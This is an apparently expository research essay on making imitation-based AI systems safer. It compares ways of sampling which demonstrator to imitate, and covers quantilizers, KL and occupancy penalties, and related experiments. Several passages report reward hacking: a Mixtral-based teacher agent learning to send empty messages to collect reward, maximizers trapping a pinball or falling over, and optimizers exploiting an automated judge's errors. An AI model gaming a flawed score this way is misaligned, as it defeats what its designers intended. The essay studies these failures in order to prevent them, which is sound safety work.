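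Control engineers use the same device when they limit the chance that a machine ever leaves a safe region. Schmid, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control*, explain that such a limit depends on the whole trajectory, but a single yes/no variable can record whether the machine has ever been in the unsafe region. They also distinguish violations that can be undone, such as an office reaching 26 °C instead of 23 °C, from those that can't, such as an aircraft crash. *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (2026) extends the state so that only the first violation in each trajectory counts. Adding up the probability of a first violation at each step gives the probability that any violation occurs. Adding up the probability of any violation at each step instead gives the expected number of violations, which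 is 1 for both ways of drawing in the reckless-person example and so hides the difference between a 1% and a 63% chance of at least one violation.

More information in the state can also make damage more likely. Suppose the damage takes five reckless steps in a row, and the state includes a count of consecutive reckless steps so far. After one such step the count is 1, and the only person in the recordings with a count of 1 is the reckless one. The system therefore stays reckless, and the probability of damage rises from about 1 in 100 million to 1%. In both examples, the extra information brings the probability of damage to what it is among people, because the state-based draw reproduces how often people are in each state. The risk therefore falls when a single act does the damage, but rises when the damage takes several reckless steps in a row.

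At the junction, the useful information is the car's position. Only bold drivers are found in the middle, so a learner that sees it is there keeps going. If the state shows only the gap in the traffic, the learner can't tell the middle of the junction from the line and again stops halfway in a quarter of cases. Recording the position also removes the need to know what a careful driver would do in the middle. The blind redraw requires this information, but the recordings can't provide it because no careful driver has been there.

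All this assumes that the designer knows which facts to record. *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (2026) gives the easily missed example of a vehicle whose average speed over some period exceeds a limit. Each state may look safe on its own, so the method labels whole and partial trajectories as safe or unsafe instead. The state-based draw also can't rule out a bad course of action that the original people could take. Laroche and colleagues prove that every trajectory those people could produce remains possible under the memoryless policy that matches them. Switching can make some of these trajectories rare, and it can also add new ones.

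### The best case for keeping one person

A fixed draw never does anything that no person in the population would do. This matters for the argument that a good imitator of humans would be very unlikely to take control of humanity. Cohen and Hutter add that very few people who gained such control would accept human extinction. Both points depend on the machine's whole course of action being one that a human might take, which is guaranteed for a perfect fixed draw but not for a blind redraw.

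If the recordings identify people, the fixed draw also lets the designer vet the system one person at a time and leave out anyone whose behaviour looks dangerous. Leaving out reckless people helps the blind redraw too, but any who are missed matter more there. If vetting reduces the reckless share from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, the probability of an irreversible act falls to 0.1% under the fixed draw but only to 9.5% under the blind redraw. At the junction, vetting people doesn't help the blind redraw, because both kinds of driver would pass. The designer would have to vet combinations of people, and 100 people over 100 steps can combine in 100¹⁰⁰ ways.

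How well vetting works depends on whether past behaviour predicts future behaviour. Among the physicians, it was a strong predictor. Hyman and colleagues found that 3.3% of those with no paid claims in the previous five years had at least one in the next five, compared with 37% of those with three or more. But most physicians have no claims, so most future trouble still came from people with clean records. Of the 883 physicians who went on to have three or more claims, 504 had none in the previous period, so rejecting every physician with a past claim would have missed more than half of these worst cases.

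### The best case for fresh draws

Frequently changing the imitated person prevents any one bad person from acting for long, even if nobody knows who that person is. For a similar reason, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Required Absences from Sensitive Positions* (1996) told US banks to keep traders and other employees in sensitive positions away from their duties for at least two consecutive weeks, because most frauds "require the continual presence of the wrongdoer". The Federal Reserve kept the rule when it revised the guidance in October 2025. Banks can also rotate assignments, and small banks may do so continuously instead of requiring absences.

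The comparison supports rotation more than it supports the blind redraw. The Federal Reserve considers it essential that another employee process the absent person's daily work, since this exposes unusual activity. The replacement sees the books and can report anything suspicious. Under the blind redraw, the next person ignores the past, so the system may stop a fraud by accident but won't detect it.

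A history-based draw also picks a person at every step, but it doesn't give this protection. In the example, one reckless step puts all the weight on the reckless person, and the system continues as that person would. A draw can interrupt a bad person only if it discards some of the evidence about who has been acting.

### How episode length changes the answer

With people who are reckless at every step, the fixed draw gives a 1% chance of an irreversible act however long the episode lasts. The blind redraw gives 1% for a single step, 9.6% for 10 steps, 63% for 100 and more than 99.99% for 1,000. The choice of draw therefore has little effect on the risk of this kind of harm in short tasks, but can account for almost all of the risk in long ones.

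The probability of sustained harm rises much more slowly with episode length. When episodes last 1,000 steps, the blind redraw produces five reckless steps in a row about once in 10 million episodes. An episode would have to last about 100 million steps for that probability to reach the fixed draw's 1%.

The length of an episode is fixed in these figures, but a designer often decides where one episode ends and the next begins. A system that works all year could imitate the same person for the year, for a day or for one task. If it runs for 100 steps and draws a new person from the whole population every k steps, it makes 100/k independent draws. The expected number of reckless steps is still 1, but the chances of harm change as follows.

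| Steps with the same person | Chance of an irreversible act | Chance of five reckless steps in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | about 1 in 100 million |
| 2 | 39% | about 1 in 21,000 |
| 4 | 22% | 0.24% |
| 5 | 18% | 18% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 9.6% |
| 100 | 1% | 1% |

Keeping each person for five steps is the worst choice in the right-hand column, because each turn is just long enough for a reckless person to finish the damage, and the system has 20 chances to pick one. With four-step turns, the system would have to pick a reckless person twice in a row for the damage to be finished. Rotation therefore protects against sustained harm only if turns are shorter than the time the harm takes. A designer who doesn't know how long that is may do better with one person throughout. Every change of person also creates another chance for a bold person to start a move that a careful person finishes, unless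 the system changes people only at safe moments, such as when the car is waiting at the line.

### Choosing between them

Most tasks can go wrong in more than one way, so the comparison has to include how much damage each failure does. If an irreversible act does harm A and five reckless steps in a row do a further harm B, the expected harm over 100 steps is 0.01(A + B) under the fixed draw and about 0.634A under the blind redraw. The blind redraw has less expected harm only if B is more than about 62 times A, and dangerous combinations of people would raise that threshold further. For long tasks, a fixed draw from vetted people is therefore usually the better starting point, with some outside means of interrupting a person who keeps behaving badly. This conclusion applies to plain imitation and could change if an optimizer selected reckless behaviour.

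| Kind of harm | Fixed or history-based draw | Blind redraw | State-based draw | Preferred draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate small damage at each reckless step | 1 reckless step on average | 1 on average | 1 on average | Any, if only the average matters |
| One irreversible act | 1% | 63% | 1% if the state records the act, 63% if not | Fixed or history-based; state-based if the state records the act |
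| Five reckless steps in a row | 1% | About 1 in 100 million | 1% if the state records the current run, about 1 in 100 million if not | Blind redraw, or turns shorter than the harm takes |
| Entering a junction and stopping in the middle | Never | 25% | Never if the state records the car's position, 25% if not | Fixed or history-based; state-based if the state records the position |

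## What an optimizer does with each kind of base distribution

If 1 person in 100 is reckless, a model that only imitates, and draws one person for the whole episode, has a 1% chance of drawing a reckless person. An optimizer picks reckless people more often than that if they score well. How much more often depends on what it ranks and on whether the base distribution draws one person for the whole episode or a new person at each step.

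### Ranking whole trajectories or single steps

A quantilizer that ranks whole trajectories gives each trajectory the same guarantee that the parcel program gave each option. If D(τ) is the probability of trajectory τ under the base distribution and Q(τ) its probability under the quantilizer, then

Q(τ) ≤ D(τ)/q.

This is expensive. The obvious method is to generate about 1/q trajectories, score them all and use the best one, and the system must be able to predict how its surroundings will respond. It is cheaper to rank only the actions available at the present step and sample from the top fraction q of those. Each action then becomes at most 1/q times as likely, given what came before. But these factors multiply, so over T steps the bound weakens to

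Q(τ) ≤ D(τ)/qᵀ.

With q = 0.5 and 10 steps, ranking whole trajectories can at most double a trajectory's probability, while ranking each step can multiply it by 1,024.

Suppose the score rewards a car for going at each of ten junctions. Under the blind redraw, the mix of bold and careful drivers goes with probability 0.5 at each junction, so "go" is exactly the top half of the actions and a step-level quantilizer with q = 0.5 always chooses it. The car is then certain to go at all ten junctions, which had a probability of 1/1,024 under the base distribution. A quantilizer that ranked whole drives with the same q would go at all ten with probability 1/512.

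Under the history-based draw, going ten times in a row already has a probability of about 0.17, because a bold driver often does so. Making it certain multiplies that probability by only 5.7. However, the system treats each "go" as evidence that it is imitating a bold driver, even though the quantilizer caused it.

A designer can rank single steps and still keep the trajectory-level guarantee by using a cut-off of q^(1/T) at each step. For an overall q of 0.5 over 10 steps, the cut-off is 0.93, which discards the worst 7% of actions at each step. For an overall q of 0.01 over 100 steps, it discards the worst 4.5%. This stricter cut-off matters when the harm depends on how actions combine, because the increases in expected damage at each step can then multiply. If each action does separate damage and doesn't affect later situations, it isn't necessary, because a cut-off of q at each step raises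 the total expected damage by at most a factor of 1/q.

### Ranking by episode and copying by step

In experiments, Carey ranked the human demonstrations by their score over a whole episode, kept the top fraction q, and trained a network on them by behaviour cloning. The selection therefore works on whole trajectories, but the trained network draws afresh at each step from the demonstrations Carey kept. The 1/q bound applies to those demonstrations, not to a clone that starts like one of them and finishes like another.

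In Hopper, the one-legged robot that Carey and a student volunteer controlled, the mixing went further. Carey trained a separate network for each of the three joints and moved each joint by the average of its network's predictions. If one player usually moved a joint forwards in a given position and the other equally often moved it back, the robot would hold the joint still, which neither player did.

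Carey compared quantilizers with plain imitation and with a program trained to maximize the score on three tasks where the score differed from what the designer wanted.

| Task | What the designer wanted | Score | What the maximizer did | Quantilizers compared with imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | Reach the finish quickly | How far right the car is | Stayed on the right-hand hill | Somewhat worse |
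| Hopper | Stay up and move forwards | Forward lean | Leaned forwards and fell over | Much better with q = 0.01, little different with larger q |
| Video Pinball | Win points without trapping the ball | Points | Trapped the ball between two bumpers | Somewhat worse |

By the designer's real standard, the quantilizers beat the maximizer on all three tasks. They did less well against plain imitation, and those results don't follow the theory. The guarantee requires that the score leave out harms but no benefits. Only Video Pinball met that condition, yet the quantilizers did best against imitation in Hopper.

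One possible reason is lack of data. With q = 0.01, the network would have had about 37 trajectories to learn from in Hopper, 9 in Mountain Car and 4 in Video Pinball. (Carey's description of the method lists values of q from 0.125 to 0.5, but the results include 0.1 and 0.01.) Another possibility is that selection reduced the mixing in Hopper, if most of the 37 best trajectories came from the same player. Carey doesn't report who produced them and didn't train on the two players separately, so we can't tell from the experiment how much harm pooling did.

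### The price of steering towards one kind of person

Many optimizers use a KL penalty instead of a cut-off. They maximize the score minus a multiple of the KL divergence between the optimized distribution P and the base distribution D. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, give the best possible result as

P(τ) ∝ D(τ) e^(βf(τ)),

where f(τ) is the score, β is the strength of the optimization, and ∝ means "proportional to". The divergence here is KL(P ‖ D), an average over what the optimized system does. Behaviour cloning uses the opposite order and averages over what people did.

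This gives a way to price an optimizer's choice of whom to imitate. Suppose a kind of person K makes up a share w of the population. Write D_K(τ) for the probability that such a person produces trajectory τ. Under the fixed draw, a share w of all episodes comes from these people, so

D(τ) ≥ w D_K(τ).

An optimizer that always imitates people of kind K therefore has a divergence of

KL(D_K ‖ D) = average of ln[D_K(τ)/D(τ)] ≤ ln(1/w).

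The penalty for choosing this kind of person doesn't depend on the length of the episode. The system incurs it once and can then act like such a person until the episode ends.

Under the blind redraw, the same argument applies to each step separately. The base probability of an action is at least w times its probability for kind K, so the penalty for imitating that kind is at most ln(1/w) at each step and T ln(1/w) in total. Both limits are exact if the two kinds of people never do the same thing. The penalty is zero at any step where everybody acts alike.

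For the reckless person, w = 0.01, so ln(1/w) is 4.6 nats. The total penalty for acting recklessly for 100 steps is 4.6 nats under the fixed draw and 460 nats under the blind redraw. Under a history-based draw, the total is also 4.6 nats, all of it applied at the first reckless step. Under a state-based draw, the penalty also applies only once if the state shows that the previous step was reckless.

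When people's behaviour overlaps, the penalties are smaller but follow the same pattern. Steering towards bold drivers, who are half the population, incurs a penalty of 0.37 nats at the first junction. The total penalties are as follows.

| Junctions | Fixed or history-based draw | Blind redraw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 nats | 0.37 nats |
| 3 | 0.60 nats | 1.10 nats |
| 10 | 0.69 nats | 3.68 nats |

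The middle column can never exceed ln 2, about 0.693, however many junctions there are.

A quantilizer's divergence from its base distribution, measured in the same units, is at most ln(1/q). With q = 0.01, the limit is 4.6 nats, which is just enough for it to imitate a one-in-a-hundred person every time.

### When the score rewards recklessness

Suppose the score gives one point for each reckless step, perhaps because reckless couriers deliver sooner, and the quantilizer ranks whole episodes of 100 steps. Under the fixed draw, the top 1% of episodes are exactly those of the reckless person, who is reckless at every step. Under the blind redraw, reckless steps are scattered at random. About two-thirds of the top 1% of episodes contain four reckless steps, most of the rest contain five, and about one in twenty contain six or more.

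| q | Average reckless steps, fixed draw | Average reckless steps, blind redraw | Chance of an irreversible act, fixed draw | Chance of an irreversible act, blind redraw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (plain imitation) | 1 | 1 | 1% | 63% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.7 | 2% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 3.0 | 10% | 100% |
| 0.01 | 100 | 4.4 | 100% | 100% |

This counts against the fixed draw, whose safety under plain imitation comes from confining recklessness to a few rare episodes. Here, those episodes get the highest scores. Harm that takes five reckless steps in a row becomes certain at q = 0.01, while under the blind redraw it happens about once in a million episodes. If one reckless step is enough to do permanent damage, the fixed draw is still safer than the blind redraw at every q above 0.01, but not at 0.01 itself.

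A KL penalty has a similar effect. Dandapanthula and colleagues analyse a model that produces bad outputs with a small probability ε and is optimized for a score that wrongly gives those outputs γ extra points. Half of the optimized model's outputs are bad once βγ reaches ln[(1 − ε)/ε], which is 4.6 for ε = 0.01. Under the fixed draw, the extra points for a reckless episode add up over all 100 steps, so a βγ of 0.046 per step is enough to make half of all episodes reckless throughout. With the same βγ per step, the blind redraw would be reckless at 1.05% of steps, compared with 1% under plain imitation.

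All this depends on the score favouring recklessness. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) proves that under a KL penalty, two outputs with equal scores keep the probability ratio they had in the base distribution. If reckless and careful couriers score equally well, the optimizer doesn't make reckless ones more common relative to careful ones. The score may still favour reckless couriers indirectly, by rewarding something else they do more often.

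The blind redraw also protects only if the optimizer ranks whole episodes. If a quantilizer ranks single steps with q = 0.01, reckless actions are exactly the top 1% at every step, so the system is reckless every time. The blind redraw also lets an optimizer select combinations of actions that no person would produce. In the example where bold drivers always go and careful drivers always hold back, the blind redraw enters the junction and stops in the middle in a quarter of crossings. If a faulty score rewarded that, a quantilizer that ranked crossings with q = 0.25 would do it every time. An optimizer with a finite KL divergence from the fixed draw could never do it, because the fixed draw gives it a probability of zero.

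### Vetting people, raising q and shortening episodes

Under the fixed draw, when reckless people score highest, quantilizing raises their share from w to w/q, up to a maximum of 1. A designer can reduce this share by vetting people to lower w, or by raising q.

If vetting cuts the reckless share from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 is reckless in 10% of episodes instead of all of them. Raising q to 0.1 as well brings this down to 1%. Random checks are a poor way to find the people the optimizer will favour, because those people are rare in the base distribution. Dandapanthula and colleagues study this problem for language models, whose developers often replace expensive human judgement with a cheap automated judge. They ask which outputs experts should label, since a few expert labels can correct the judge before training.

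Suppose 1% of outputs are bad, spread evenly over 100 varieties, and each label corrects the judge only for the output that the expert saw. By the paper's bounds, 7,000 labels on ordinary outputs aren't enough, because with 95% probability a strongly optimized model will still produce bad outputs at least a tenth of the time. About 1,540 are enough if the developer chooses outputs that would become common under optimization against some plausible corrected judge. In experiments on writing clinical notes and on sycophancy, the model still exploited the judge's errors after the judge was corrected with ordinary outputs, while the paper's method reduced the problem. By analogy, a designer who vets demonstrators should check the highest-scoring ones most carefully.

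Raising q protects against people whom vetting misses, but it lowers performance. With q = 0.5, the system is only as good as the better half of human episodes. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, argues that quantilizers restrict an agent's planning everywhere, even where there is no danger, and are unlikely to be worth using. *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a forum post about quantilizing a language model that writes as a good person would, is also skeptical, but on safety grounds. It warns that the model might happen to write as someone who only thinks they are good. A smaller q would make things worse by selecting more extreme characters, such as a biologist more capable than anyone alive or a deceptive AI posing as one.

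Shortening the episode limits how long a reckless person can act. Suppose the system draws a new person every 10 steps, and the quantilizer still ranks the full 100 steps with q = 0.01. The selected runs then contain about 14 reckless steps on average instead of 100, because the system rarely draws the reckless person more than once. But if the designer quantilizes each 10-step stretch separately with q = 0.01, the system picks the reckless person every time and all 100 steps are reckless again. To keep the overall q at 0.01, the designer would need a q of about 0.63 for each stretch.

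*MONA* (2025) trains an agent to optimize one step at a time, the shortest possible episode. An overseer who thinks about the longer term approves or disapproves of each step. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* reports that this can prevent language-model agents from exploiting a faulty score through multi-step plans. This training removes the incentive to be reckless now for a reward later. It would not help if the overseer mistakenly approved of the reckless step itself, since the agent would then choose that step again at every turn.

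### People whom the imitator only imagines

So far, w has been a share of real people, so nobody could steer the system towards a person who doesn't exist. But a learned imitator is trained on a limited number of people in a limited number of situations, so it gives some probability to behaviour that no real person would show.

Standard training doesn't rule this out. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues point out in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) that it makes KL(people ‖ imitator) small, whereas safety depends on KL(optimized system ‖ people). Suppose people never forge the delivery log, but the imitator forges it once in 1,000 deliveries. KL(people ‖ imitator) could still be small. An optimized system that forged the log equally often would have zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the people.

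Their main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator that considers every computer program that could be generating the demonstrators' actions. It gives a program of n bits a starting weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so simpler explanations count for more. As it watches people, it updates these weights by Bayes' rule, as the history-based draw does, but over all possible demonstrators instead of a known population.

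For any event E that has never happened before, such as the first arrival of a certain kind of message, each program that imitates people well has a counterpart that behaves identically until E happens and then does whatever maximizes the score. The second program is longer by some number of bits, Δ, because it must also contain descriptions of E, the score and a target for how well to do, as well as a search procedure. Its starting weight is therefore at least 2^(−Δ) times that of the first program. Observing people can't change this ratio before E happens, because the two programs make the same predictions until then.

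So when E happens, demonstrators who start maximizing the score at that moment have at least 2^(−Δ) of the imitator's total weight. By the ln(1/w) argument, steering towards them adds at most Δ ln 2 nats of divergence, or about 0.69 nats per bit. If the description took 20 bits, 14 nats would be enough, however long the system ran. An optimizer can imitate people with no divergence until something new happens, then use all the divergence it is allowed.

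More data hardly helps. The number of demonstrations does not appear in the theorem's bound, and it matters only because more demonstrations leave fewer simple events that would still be new. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet occurred grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

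The theorem weakens the case for vetting demonstrators. A designer could interview every demonstrator and find nobody reckless, and the imitator would still contain imagined reckless ones. Drawing one program for the whole episode would have the same weakness, since it gives each trajectory the same probability as redrawing at each step based on the history. The ideal imitator is impossible to compute, so whether real networks have the same weakness is an empirical question. The argument also matters most if near-maximal scores are dangerous, as the paper assumes.

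### A teacher who learned to say nothing

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral-8x7B, a language model. An agent plays a teacher chatting with a student. Mixtral writes the student's lines and also serves as the base distribution for the teacher's. After each student reply, another model rates how positive the reply's tone is, from 0 to 1, and the teacher gets that rating as a reward. An episode lasts 256 tokens, which are short pieces of text.

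Most developers apply a fixed KL penalty per token. The researchers had trouble tuning one, because once the agent found a good enough strategy, it could ignore the penalty. They instead built a network whose total KL divergence could not exceed a limit of 10 or 20 nats per episode. They trained three agents with the 20-nat limit and four with the 10-nat limit, and discarded one of the four because it got much less reward than the others.

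The agents learned to send empty messages, because the student tends to reply to an empty message with another, which counts as neutral and gets a reward of 0.5. The agents used much of their allowance of nats on the first few empty messages. After that, Mixtral itself predicted more silence, so staying silent used very few nats. With 20 nats, the agent could do this reliably, and it also switched from double to single line spacing to fit more rewards into the episode. With 10 nats, it only partly succeeded.

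If a system always shows some behaviour and stays within 10 nats of its base distribution, the base distribution must show that behaviour in at least one of every e¹⁰ episodes, or about one in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one human conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who keeps answering with silence. If they are right, silent teachers are more common in Mixtral's output than in human conversations, and the optimizer found that behaviour.

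They also doubled the episode to 512 tokens and kept the same total allowance, which halved the average divergence per token. The share of empty messages stayed about the same with an allowance of 10 nats and rose with 20. They advise limiting the total divergence over an episode, because an average per token can look harmlessly small. The ln(1/w) calculation supports this advice, since an average of 0.046 nats per step over 100 steps is enough to imitate a one-in-a-hundred person throughout.

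GPT-3.5-turbo, another language model, compared pairs of transcripts. It preferred the unoptimized teacher's transcript to the 20-nat agent's in 88.7% of comparisons and to the 10-nat agent's in 84.7%. It preferred the 10-nat agent's transcript to the 20-nat agent's in 82.3%.

The experiment supports the claim that an imitator gives too much weight to simple behaviour and that an optimizer can easily exploit this. It doesn't test whether near-maximal scores generally come from simple policies, as the researchers acknowledge. The harm was also mild, since a teacher who stays silent is at worst being rude.

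In 2024, Cohen and colleagues wrote that all cutting-edge language models were trained with a KL penalty. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that developers now sometimes leave it out, and cites the teams behind GLM-4.5 and Olmo. Those models lack even the protection that the theorem shows to be limited. Cohen has also looked for safeguards that don't rely on distance from a base distribution. In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) study a Bayesian agent whose real rewards are between 0 and 1 but which believes that a very large negative reward is possible. After a long run of high rewards, the agent avoids novel schemes because they could add little reward and might bring the large negative one. The 2024 paper proposed an imitator that asks a person for help when it is unsure what people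 would do.

### Penalties on visited states

A KL penalty usually measures how far the optimized system's choice of action departs from the base policy's in each state the system reaches. *MONA* lists a general objection to such penalties, that distance from a safe policy may have nothing to do with risk. A small change in action can lead step by step to a state the base policy would almost never reach.

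*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proposes comparing how often the optimized and base policies visit each state and take each action there, called the occupancy measure. In one example, a controller gives insulin to a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes, and its score emphasizes the cost of insulin. The optimized controller gives only slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step, so a penalty on actions stays small. But the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range, so a penalty on visited states becomes large.

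They also prove a guarantee. Let r be the correlation between the score and the designer's real goal over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Measure improvements over the base policy in standard deviations. Then

real improvement ≥ (1/r) × [improvement in score − √((1 − r²) χ²)],

where χ² is another measure of how far one distribution departs from another. It is the average, over the optimized policy's visits, of the ratio between the new and old frequencies, minus 1. With r = 0.8 and χ² = 1, a policy that raises the score by one standard deviation improves the real goal by at least half of one. With χ² = 4 the bound falls below zero and guarantees nothing. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty on actions alone can give a guarantee of this kind.

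They tested the penalties in simulations. The table gives the median real performance over five runs, where higher is better. The glucose and traffic figures are in thousands.

| Task | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | KL on visits | χ² on visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose control | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
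| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Watering tomatoes in a grid world | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.86 | 9.17 |

Each result uses the penalty strength that worked best. A designer who couldn't measure the real goal would have to guess that strength. Even at its best strength, the penalty on actions barely changed the outcome for pandemic policy and did slightly worse than the base policy for glucose, while the penalty on visits improved on the base policy in every task. For a chatbot that writes a single response, the two penalties are the same, because the whole response counts as one action. Laidlaw and colleagues expected the penalties to differ once developers optimized language models over long conversations and tool use.

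Derman and Strauch's theorem shows that the fixed draw visits each state, and takes each action there, as often as the state-based draw does. A penalty on visits is therefore the same for both.

The same is true of a quantilizer designed for harm that adds up over steps. Suppose each state has a hidden penalty of zero or more, and the penalties average k over the states that people visit. In the worst case, the whole penalty is on the state whose frequency the optimizer has raised most. If the optimizer visits that state m times as often as people do, its average penalty is km. The designer can then choose the policy with the highest average score minus km, called the quantilal policy.

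If the score also adds up over states, both parts of this objective depend only on how often the policy visits each state. So by the same theorem, the designer can always choose a memoryless quantilal policy, which depends only on the present state and the step number. If the designer discounts later steps at a constant rate, the policy doesn't need the step number either. It may still have to choose actions at random, unlike an ordinary optimal policy.

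When harm adds up over states, the system gains nothing by remembering whom it has been imitating. But the method can miss other kinds of harm. Suppose the state shows only whether the latest step was reckless, people are reckless at 1% of steps, and the designer allows no state to become more than 10 times as common as it is among people. The system may then be reckless at 10% of steps. The method treats being reckless throughout 10% of episodes as equally good as being reckless at a random 10% of the steps in every episode. In a 100-step episode, the chance of at least one irreversible act is 10% in the first case and over 99.99% in the second. The chance of five reckless steps in a row is 10% in the first case and about 0.09% in the second.

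The remedy is again to record the relevant part of the past in the state. If a special state marks the first irreversible act of an episode, people reach it in 1% of episodes, so the factor-of-10 limit allows the optimized system to reach it in at most 10%.

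## Experiments that compare one leader, taking turns and voting

The arguments for and against imitating one person for a whole episode have so far relied mostly on calculations about invented populations. A few research groups have compared the alternatives in experiments, using online workers who steer a robot together, a game-playing agent with several conflicting estimates, and chess programs that imitate many players. Some of these experiments also include voting, in which the system takes the action most people would take.

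### Several people steering one robot

In *Real-time Crowd Control of Existing Interfaces*, Lasecki, Murray and colleagues (2011) let several online workers control the same machine at once. The workers watched live video and pressed keys, and a program combined their key presses according to one of five rules. In the first task, they had to drive a small wheeled robot around some obstacles to a tea kettle a few feet away. The researchers ran ten trials with each rule and stopped any that lasted more than ten minutes. About three workers were active in any one second.

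| Rule | Who controls the robot | Trials completed | Average completion time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solo | One worker throughout | 4 of 10 | 56 seconds |
| Leader | The worker who has agreed most with the others, chosen again every second | 10 of 10 | 102 seconds |
| Active | A random worker, replaced only if they stop responding | 10 of 10 | 166 seconds |
| Mob | Everybody, since every key press goes to the robot | 8 of 10 | 206 seconds |
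| Vote | The most popular action in each second, with more weight for workers who have agreed with the others | 8 of 10 | 232 seconds |

The active rule is close to a fixed draw. The mob rule is the closest to drawing a new person at every step, but the workers could see where the robot was, so it resembles the state-based draw more than the blind redraw.

Solo control did badly because workers who didn't finish quickly tended to disconnect. An imitated person can't disconnect, so we can learn little about imitation from these failures. The 56-second figure also makes solo control look faster than it was, because it leaves out the slower workers who quit.

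Lasecki and colleagues explain that mixing can go wrong when some workers want to pass an obstacle on the left and others on the right. A small shift in who is pressing keys can then change the robot's direction halfway, and the robot may hit the obstacle even though every worker planned to avoid it. The car that enters a junction and then stops has the same problem.

With only ten trials per rule, the difference between eight completions and ten could easily be due to chance. The result was much clearer in the second task, where workers copied a table from a photograph of a whiteboard into a spreadsheet. They succeeded in 9 of 10 trials under both the leader and active rules, and in none under the vote rule.

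The researchers designed the robot task to have only one general route, but people could reasonably fill in the spreadsheet in different orders. If one worker starts with the top row and another with the first column, both are right, but a vote between their key presses can produce nonsense. Timing probably made this worse, because workers took 0.85 seconds on average to respond in a simple typing test and the program counted votes in one-second windows. The votes of two people carrying out the same plan could therefore fall in different windows. An imitator that calculates what everyone would do at the same moment would avoid the timing problem, but people would still disagree about which cell to fill in first.

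### Plans that pay only at the end

An agent that learns by trial and error faces a similar choice when it doesn't know which plan is best. In Thompson sampling, an old method, the agent picks a hypothesis at random, according to how likely it is to be right, and acts as if it were true. For one-off decisions, the agent can pick a new hypothesis each time. In posterior sampling for longer tasks, it picks one at the start of each episode and keeps it until the end.

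Osband, Blundell and colleagues (2016) tested whether keeping one hypothesis for a whole episode matters in *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN*. Their agent, Bootstrapped DQN, uses a neural network with several "heads", each of which separately estimates how much reward an action will eventually bring. It picks a head at random at the start of each episode and follows it throughout. They compared it with an agent that picked a new head at every step and with one that took a majority vote of the heads.

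The test used a row of N positions. The agent started near the left end, where there was a small reward, and had N + 9 steps to find a much larger one at the far right. There was no reward in between, so an agent that turned back after going most of the way earned no more than one that never set out. The task counted as learned after 100 episodes with the best possible score.

Only the agent that kept one head performed well as the row grew longer. For a row of N positions, Osband and colleagues give a lower limit of 99 + 2^(N−11) episodes, on average, for any method that doesn't plan its exploration over several steps. That is 611 episodes for 20 positions and 524,387 for 30. Each run lasted 2,000 episodes, so such methods would be expected to fail at about 22 positions or more.

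A simplified calculation shows why taking turns and voting fail. Suppose there are ten heads and 30 positions. One head favours going right all the way, which takes 28 moves, and the other nine always favour going left. An agent that keeps one randomly chosen head for the whole episode goes right all the way in one episode out of ten. An agent that picks a new head at random at every step does so with probability 1 in 10²⁸. Under majority voting it never happens, because the nine heads that favour left outvote the one that favours right.

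Redrawing a head at each step hurts exploration only because the draws don't depend on the history. If they did, redrawing would explore exactly as well as keeping one head.

Osband and colleagues also trained their agent, with ten heads, on 49 Atari video games. It reached human-level scores about 30% faster on average than a standard agent that explores by occasionally taking a random action. In Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are far apart, it reached the first key after 20 million frames, while the standard agent found no reward in 200 million. But it didn't learn properly from that success, and across all the games its best scores were similar to the standard agent's. No agent in the Atari experiments explored by picking a new head at every step or by voting, so the three methods were compared only on the simpler task.

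The researchers did use voting to measure the trained agent's Atari scores, and the vote often did better than any single head. The heads had learned quite different ways of playing, but they agreed at the crucial moments and differed mainly where the choice mattered less, so mixing them did little damage. The agent benefited from keeping one head while it was still looking for a good plan, and from voting once every head had one.

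The heads are one learner's guesses, not people, but the same arithmetic applies to an imitator. If one demonstrator in ten knows a 28-step procedure that nobody else would attempt, a blind redraw will practically never complete it. A blind redraw protects against embezzlers for the same reason. It makes all unusual long plans very unlikely, whether they are harmful or useful.

### Handing on a half-finished problem

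A newcomer could in principle finish somebody else's plan if the situation showed the plan. In 2018 Ought, a research organization, tested this with programmers. In *Solving math problems by relay*, Goldhaber and Evans describe how each volunteer worked on a mathematical programming problem for ten minutes, then passed the code and a page of notes to somebody who hadn't seen the problem. They estimated that one programmer working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes.

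The 103 volunteers worked for 48 hours in total and solved four of the 40 problems they started. In the longest relay, 41 people worked on the same problem for almost seven hours without solving it, because nobody had enough time to understand the program and find the mistake in one line of its code. On another problem, the final answer was wrong by about one part in a hundred million.

The result is weak evidence against taking turns. Many problems attracted only a few people, so some relays ended before anyone could reasonably have finished. Goldhaber and Evans also didn't run a careful comparison with people working alone, and they suggest that teams might improve with practice.

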